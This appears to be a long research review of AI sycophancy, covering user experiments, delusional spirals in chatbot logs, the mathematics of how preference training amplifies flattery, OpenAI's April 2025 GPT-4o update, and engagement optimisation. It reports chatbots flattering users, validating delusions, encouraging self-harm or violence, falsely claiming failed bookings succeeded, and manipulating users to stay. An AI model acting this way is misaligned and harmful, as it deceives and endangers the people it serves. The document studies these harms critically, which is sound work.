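Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically and then tested it on people. In their analysis, a sycophantic system takes its examples from what the user already believes, not from the world. Each user becomes more certain, but the average belief across many users gets no closer to the truth. The simulated users of the always-sycophantic chatbot follow the same pattern. Half become sure of the truth and half become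 sure of the falsehood, so their average belief does not change.

In the test, 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. A chatbot first showed them 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence, then the chatbot showed them another set. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but in tasks like this many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". The set 8-10-12 fits that guess, so they learn nothing from it, while 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

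Among people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% did when GPT-5.1 chose the sets without instructions about which to choose, similar to the 8.4% for a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 in the GPT-5.1 group. An ordinary chatbot therefore left people more confident in their guesses and less likely to be right than random sets did, although nobody had told it to agree with them.

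The researchers told a separate chatbot to praise participants' thinking. Its users did no worse than those of the ordinary chatbot, and 11.8% of them found the rule. This suggests that the examples a system chooses may matter more than its compliments. However, the task took only about five minutes, and a wrong guess harmed nobody. People in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, so the confidence figures may be somewhat inaccurate.

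### Ordinary conversations and how users rated them

Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked mainly for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

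These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first category. The rates also vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. When the system distorted beliefs, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and less often by making up information. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew worse as the user built on each confirmation.

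Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Some, for example, came to believe they were under coordinated surveillance, and ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The consequences included financial losses, legal trouble and isolation. Most of these users went on believing what the system had confirmed. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed untrue to themselves, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, and some said the message "wasn't me".

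The researchers could see only single conversations, so these figures are probably too low. They also could not tell what a user would have believed without Claude. Someone who was already convinced they were being followed might have ended the same relationships anyway. The classifiers make mistakes too, and the researchers caution against treating the rates as precise.

To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true for each type of potential distortion (of beliefs, value judgments and actions) and was consistent across subjects.

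Ratings were also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted, or made value judgments, against their own values, probably because the signs of this included expressions of regret. Ratings therefore do seem to reflect some harms, namely those that users notice. The inventor may give a lower rating after regretting a scornful letter to a colleague, but has no reason to complain after wrongly becoming sure of the device.

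This evidence is also limited because few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. A rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have liked Claude's patience rather than its agreement. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings do show that people in these conversations were not, on the whole, dissatisfied.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would correct for this. They used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw out disempowering replies. The researchers had the reward model pick the best reply from larger and larger samples of these, which imitates training a model more and more strongly to satisfy it. If the reward model had penalised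 disempowering replies, they would have become rarer as the samples grew, but their frequency barely changed.

The reward model's scores thus did not show the preference that users' ratings suggest, but they did not reliably counteract it either. Some of the replies it let through may have been harmless, because the researchers' grader could classify a direct answer to a request for a moral verdict as disempowering, and some people who ask for an opinion just want to hear one.

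### Conversations that ended in delusion

The most serious evidence comes from people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. He came to suspect the chatbot was flattering him, but this did not stop his delusions. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases.

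Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one marker of sycophancy. But one marker was summarising what the user had said to show understanding, which good listeners also do. More tellingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

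The chatbots also responded badly to some users in danger. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one of the 19 participants died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10%. They also encouraged some users who expressed violent thoughts, but the paper gives the share as 17% in one place and 33% in another. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

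These people often valued the conversations highly. All of them expressed affection for the chatbot, and some exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it over a few months. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely both to express love and to keep talking.

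It is also unclear how much the chatbots contributed to the delusions. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or comparison group, and they recruited people who already reported harm, many of them through a support group. They also left out records that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore cannot show how common such cases are or whether these people would have become ill anyway. But it does show that the chatbots repeatedly confirmed beliefs that a concerned friend would have questioned. Since affirmation changed people's judgments in the experiments that assigned it at random, the chatbots probably made at least some of these cases worse.

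### Longer use and the people who benefit

Most of the experiments lasted minutes, while people may use a chat system for years. Researchers have also followed a representative sample of the US population for three weeks. From the start, the sycophantic chatbot gave users the kind of emotional support they would usually expect from close friends and family. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from those friends and family. This could benefit someone whose family gives bad advice or who has nobody to ask, but for others it means hearing less from the people most likely to disagree with them.

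Chatbots can also improve people's health. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot among US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Participants who used it had significantly fewer symptoms than those on a waiting list. The trial shows that long, personal conversations with a chatbot need not be harmful, but it provides little evidence about flattery, since the developers built the chatbot for treatment. Being on a waiting list is also easy to improve on, and the comparison does not show whether the chatbot was better than a human therapist or a different program.

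Benefits like these are compatible with the first premise, but they affect what a company should do about the harm. Many users benefit from warm and personal conversation, and removing it would take those benefits away. The company therefore needs some way to tell the inventor who needs encouragement from the one who is about to resign because of it, and a thumbs-up from each of them looks the same.

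## How training on approval produces harmful answers

Some people give a thumbs-up to answers that harm them, but this affects other users only if a company acts on the ratings. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that companies do, both when they train a system and when they choose which version to release. Commercial motives also influence that choice. The effect of training is easier to isolate because a formula describes the result it is meant to produce.

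### How training magnifies a preference

Developers who train an assistant against a reward model usually maximise the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. For the usual measure of distance, this problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as a standard result. For a given prompt, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

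(starting model's probability of that answer) × exp(reward / β)

The reward is the reward model's score, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. "Proportional" means one multiplies the probability of every answer in this way, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A large β heavily penalises departures from the starting model, so the factors are all close to 1 and the probabilities change little. If β is small, the scores largely determine the probabilities.

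Suppose the inventor asks whether to resign and the system has only two possible replies, one flattering and one candid. The starting model gives the flattering reply 20% of the time, and β is 0.5. The flattering reply scores one point higher than the candid one. Only the difference in scores matters, so the candid reply can count as 0 and the flattering one as 1.

1. For the candid reply, 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8.
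2. For the flattering reply, 0.2 × exp(1/0.5) = 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48.
3. After rescaling, the flattering reply has a probability of 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.8), or about 65%.

The same ratings produce very different systems depending on β:

| β | Factor for the flattering reply | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

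A one-point difference means that a rater would choose the flattering reply 73% of the time and the candid one 27% of the time. Yet with β at 0.1, the trained model almost never gives the candid reply. Repeating the training also makes candid replies rarer. If the developer takes the 65% model as a new starting point and trains it again with the same scores and β = 0.5, it gives the flattering reply 93% of the time.

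Developers cannot avoid this by skipping the reward model, because Rafailov and colleagues designed direct preference optimisation, which does skip it, to reach the same solution. Real training only approximates that solution, because models have limited capacity and developers stop early. By the same formula, if the candid reply scored one point higher than the flattering one, training would cut flattery from 20% to about 3%.

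### When flattery earns the higher score

In the worked example, the flattering reply had the higher score. More generally, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), this kind of training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates with reward among the answers the starting model would give. Strictly, it has to correlate with exp(reward / β), not with the reward itself.

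When training is gentle, comparing the average scores of flattering and candid replies is usually enough to predict which kind will become more common. When training is strong, a few extreme scores can decide the outcome. Suppose candid replies to the inventor always score 1, while nine in ten flattering replies are clumsy and score 0, and the tenth is superbly written and scores 4. Flattery then has the lower average score, 0.4. Gentle training (β = 5) reduces the share of flattering replies slightly, from 20% to 19%. Strong training (β = 0.5) makes the superb replies so much more likely that the share rises to 91%, although a developer who checked only the average scores would have expected it to fall.

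How much training can amplify flattery also depends on the starting model. It can do so most when the model sometimes agrees with a user's mistake and sometimes corrects it, and very little when the model almost always corrects the mistake, whatever the user believes.

The correlation that training amplifies is already in the preference data, where it comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. The researchers suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows it is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and take the correction for an error. The second problem should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions, so the researchers conjecture, but did not test, that such ratings produce more sycophantic systems than ratings from independent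 judges. If they are right, thumbs-up data is especially prone to this problem, because the users who asked the questions rate the answers.

One study tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Training on these scores would therefore have made the model less sycophantic on most questions but more sycophantic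 on a large minority.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in the human choices themselves. For three collections of human comparisons, they used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

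| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is reasonable, because people should prefer agreement when the user is right. The researchers conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. But the Chatbot Arena figure is large for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the kind that come up when people ask a chat system to take their side in a quarrel. This fits the conjecture about self-rating, because Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging answers to their own requests, although the collections differ in many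 other ways.

A weak preference may still have a strong effect after training. As a rough illustration, if ties count as half a win for each side, the 10.6-point gap in HH-RLHF corresponds to a score difference of about 0.21. This would raise a reply's probability from 20% to 28% with β at 0.5, but to 68% with β at 0.1. Because many user claims are valid, a reward model might also learn that agreement is good in general and favour it even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not test it by training a model on the data.

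### Sycophancy that starts before approval

Some sycophancy is present before models are trained on human preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the pre-trained model through each stage of post-training. They asked multiple-choice questions and either put someone's claim about the answer in the prompt or objected after the model had answered.

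Every pre-trained model shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Models learn this kind of deference from ordinary text, and post-training mostly preserved their ranking of sources. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than the pre-trained model it came from.

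That seems to support the second premise, but the habit appeared as soon as developers had trained the models to imitate good answers, before they used any preference data. Later training on preferences made it less common in the Tülu 3 family of models, while in the OLMo 2 family it became more common at every stage. The example answers may have come from models already shaped by approval, so approval could still have contributed indirectly. Yao and colleagues could not tell which ingredient was responsible. Their main experiments used fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and did not cover praise or personal advice.

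Approval is therefore one source of sycophancy among several. It can make an existing habit stronger or weaker, depending on which answers score well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of training on approval increasing sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had combined several changes, including some to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

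To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the candid reply to the inventor scores 1 point higher than the flattering reply on the primary reward but 2 points lower on predicted thumbs-up. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and thumbs-up 10%, the candid reply leads by 0.7 points overall. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With β at 0.5 and flattery starting at 20%, training would reduce flattery to 6% in the first case and raise it to 27% in the second, even though both systems give the primary reward more weight than thumbs-up.

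None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The results of its standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users had responded well.

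The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, the company knew that something was wrong. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

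Both halves of the second premise fit these events. Approval changed the training, and approval in the A/B test then outweighed the concerns of people who had noticed the result. The cause is less certain. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report how much the thumbs-up reward added to the sycophancy. The reward might have done no harm without the other changes. The episode ended quickly because people inside and outside the company could see the flattery. A change that affected fewer users, or was less visible to them, might have lasted longer.

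### Harm aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, created a change of that kind on purpose. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. There were four settings:

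- In therapy-style conversations, the user wanted to do something harmful and rewarded encouragement.
- In a booking service, the booking failed, but the user could see only what the assistant reported.
- In conversations about a risky choice, the user was undecided, and rated later answers higher if the choice had felt good at first.
- In political conversations, the user rewarded agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged dangerous plans, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of bad choices and endorsed extreme opinions.

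Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot rewards encouragement to do harm, so the researchers repeated that experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users did. The conversations began with background about the user, which implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to them and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It still learned to tell the groups apart when the background did not describe anyone as gullible.

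The good feedback from the other 98% may not outweigh the bad, because the exponential formula applies to each prompt separately. If something in the conversation reveals what kind of user is present, only the ratings for that kind of prompt determine the ideal answer. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, since the model usually knows nothing about them, but a user's messages and any stored profile can reveal a great deal.

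Training often made no difference to scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, even when all the simulated users rewarded harm. When only 2% did, the trained model's scores matched the original model's. Benchmarks average over typical prompts, and this model behaved well on those.

Mixing conversations from safety datasets into the training, in some runs as up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and in some settings it removed much of the problem. In others, the trained model replaced an obvious form of misconduct with a subtler one that the filter was less likely to catch.

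These experiments show that training on approval can produce harmful answers, but not how often it does. The models are old and small by present standards, although the researchers found similar behaviour in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and they call the one about risky choices unrealistic. No real person gave a rating. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding answers, though the stakes were lower. The simulations do show that initial safety training and good average scores do not guarantee that a system treats every group of users well.

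### Training for a warm manner

Approval can also lead to harm indirectly, if a company responds to it by making its system friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses, without using ratings or a reward model.

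The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, even without a false belief.

To check whether the training process itself was to blame, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, whose score on the knowledge test fell by 8.6 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a developer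 who relied on the usual tests could easily have missed the problem.

The researchers suggest that warmth and candour often conflict in the human conversations from which models learn, so training a model to sound warm also teaches it to avoid contradicting people. At Meta, training on heart reactions made the assistant more "positive and bubbly", so companies that reward approval may well train for warmth without meaning to. Rewarding warmth and accuracy together might avoid this conflict, as might training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. The researchers propose these approaches but did not test them. The warm and cold responses may also have differed in ways other than warmth.

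### What happens when the system knows the user

Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a system receives information about its user. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this effect in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages that invited undue agreement, each tailored to an invented user, and varied what the model could read before each message.

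Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Past conversations raised the rate by about two points, even when they came from a different user, while a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered it slightly. The user's profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

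In the inventor's case, a stored note saying that the user values boldness and dislikes timid advice might make the system less likely to mention the missing measurements. The note would be accurate and might be useful for other purposes, but it would also show what the inventor wants to hear. Real memories are often less complete than the study's profiles, and the study's messages were written to provoke agreement, so it does not show how much memory increases sycophancy in everyday use.

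The experiment did not test whether the models had learned to use profiles this way from training on approval. But the two effects could reinforce each other. Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat users differently because users' backgrounds predicted what they would reward, and a memory feature gives a model that kind of information.

### Whether balancing many signals is enough

Developers can object that this does not describe their current methods, because no leading company trains its assistant on thumbs-up ratings alone. They can argue that since training reduces flattery whenever the total reward favours candour, the problem should be solved by a good enough mix of signals, including accuracy, safety and AI judges' ratings.

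There is evidence that developers can greatly reduce inappropriate agreement. Without any profile, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately with between 0.2% and 48% of the messages, so a chat system need not have a high rate. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) found similarly large differences among 18 models. Its score measures how far a model's expressed confidence in a claim follows the user's apparent belief when the user has given no new evidence. A score of 20 means that the model's confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief. In ordinary conversation in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 28.

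Balancing many training signals can still fail if one of them changes, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Adding AI judges does not necessarily help, because they may reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small model with judges for 20 such qualities, and trained it again with judges that favoured the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of judges and 36.9% with the second. This difference is modest, though it was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had also picked qualities likely to cause the problem, and when they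 picked 20 at random, the effect went in both directions. But a company could easily choose supportiveness as a goal. In the study of Claude conversations, Anthropic's own reward model also failed to make disempowering replies rarer.

Companies can correct a bad mixture if they measure the right outcome. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team relied mainly on choices by trained annotators, because users' reactions were noisy, and used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select training examples. A reward model trained on user conversations still rated the twelfth version's answers as better more than 70% of the time, while real users engaged with that version less. It also used far more emojis than before. The team could notice both problems and adjust the data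 for later versions because they measured engagement directly in live tests. Those measurements would not have alerted them to a harm that left engagement unchanged or increased it.

Success in one kind of use may not carry over to another either. Botas and colleagues also tested requests for tasks that assumed a doubtful claim was true, keeping only those where its truth clearly mattered. Every model deferred more to the user in these cases. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 1 to 19, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 7 to 18 and GLM-5.2's from 28 to 70. A system that questions the device when the inventor asks about it might therefore repeat the claimed savings without comment when the inventor asks for a letter to investors. The tests used single messages about factual claims, so a low score is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an inventor's plans and hopes over many evenings.

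## Engagement as a goal, and the pressures on companies

A company can profit from how much people use its chat system, whatever they think of each answer. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is therefore partly about commercial incentives. Even a company that stopped training on ratings might favour harmful answers because those answers keep customers.

Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system to increase how long or how often people use it, or how attached they become to it. Companies usually track conversation length, the number of daily users, or retention (the share of new users who are still active some time later). They can train a system directly on these figures, test several versions and release the one people use most, or add features that encourage people to continue, such as follow-up questions, memory and personas.

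### Engaging without flattering, and the reverse

A system can be engaging without being sycophantic. A good language tutor corrects pupils constantly, and they come back because they are learning. Flattery can also shorten a conversation. An inventor told that the plan is perfect may close the app and resign from their job, while one told that the device needs testing may return the next week with the results.

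Meta's experiment with heart reactions suggests that approval and engagement can diverge. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. If the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But the versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to bring conversations to a close. The researchers suspect that this pleased users in the short term but reduced engagement, though they did not report retention for those versions.

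### Training on whether people keep chatting

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. One model predicted whether the user would keep chatting after a reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, normally four, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Selecting replies this way did not change the chatbot itself, but it favoured the same kinds of reply that training the chatbot on the scores would have.

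The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three increases in retention were well outside the margin of error of about 4.5 points. The version that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in the number of people returning a month later. Perhaps replies that prompt one more message often don't leave people glad they used the app. In other tests, reward models trained on users' star ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%, and the one that predicted the top rating had no clear effect.

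Chai therefore set out to increase engagement and succeeded. The researchers measured neither flattery nor welfare, so it is unknown whether the chatbot also became more sycophantic. They assumed that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves. The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some results, and the chatbot was far weaker than current ones.

### Choosing versions by usage figures

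Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, chooses between versions of it by whether users return the next day. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of this process. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and rewrote the chatbot's instructions, clinicians reviewed the new versions, and the company tested up to three of them on users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the version that most increased next-day retention, if any did. The gains add up to 29.4%, but choosing the best result each time favours versions that did well by luck. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

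In the fourth round, this process produced a much more sycophantic version. The agents had written it to keep replies brief, and its retention was acceptable, but the company's automatic checks flagged 13.8% of its messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the version already in use. Slingshot bars any version that does worse on sycophancy or safety, so it rejected this one. The next round's winner, labelled "Honest over agreeable", raised retention by about 5%, or 2.6% after the correction, so honesty does not always reduce retention. But because the rule had already removed the most sycophantic candidate, the results do not show which versions would have won over time if the company had selected for retention alone.

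Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a goal partly because symptoms change too slowly to measure in each test. They cite a study in which people who used Ash more also improved more. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Neither association shows that using the chatbot caused the outcome, since people may use Ash more because it is helping, or ChatGPT more because they are lonely. Still, a company cannot assume that a user who keeps returning is doing well.

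Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, and their article is the most detailed account of how the company weighed usage against sycophancy. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test for the April 2025 update were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released, which adds to the company's own account of the update. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep the conversation going.

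Withdrawing that version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported, in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), that OpenAI had relied heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT displayed these pairs millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on the choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the number of daily users rose sharply. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned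 against relying on it too much.

These accounts show that OpenAI trained on users' preferences and that usage figures influenced what it released, but not that it trained GPT-4o directly to increase daily use or that anyone there wanted it to flatter people. In December 2025, Altman called for "better use of user signals", which Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took to mean pursuing engagement even if this made the model more sycophantic. That is a prediction about the training's effect, and other training signals could prevent the sycophancy. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Many users surely do return for that reason, but the same figure also counts people who return because the system agrees with them.

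### Goodbyes, memory and personas

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and some of these chatbots try to stop people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

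| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted that the user would miss something, or claimed to need the user. Others role-played physically holding the user back. Flourish was the only app that gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

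To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies had smaller effects, but all kept people longer than the ordinary farewell. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the others. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

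A minute and a half is little time to lose, and many users never say goodbye at all. On Flourish, only 11.5% of conversations contained a farewell, though the share was higher among longer ones. It is unclear whether the companies intended this. De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of the apps earn more when people stay, but the researchers had no access to the companies' training data or decisions. A chatbot that plays a possessive lover may behave this way because possessive lovers in fiction do. Even so, a company that reads its chatbot's farewells can see the problem, and Flourish's results suggest that it can be avoided.

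Less is known about how memory and personas affect engagement. A persona can make a system more pleasant to use, and memory saves users from repeating themselves, so companies have good reasons to offer both. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that outsiders could not answer, including whether companies had tested if longer memory increases subscriptions and whether they tie executive pay to user growth. Some companies now let users choose a personality, but Raphaël Raux, an MIT researcher quoted in LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, says developers disclose little about how they adjust sycophancy or whether the adjustments help.

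### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It later began sending sensitive parts of GPT-4o conversations to a newer model, and users objected to that too.

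Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by mid-October Altman was saying OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

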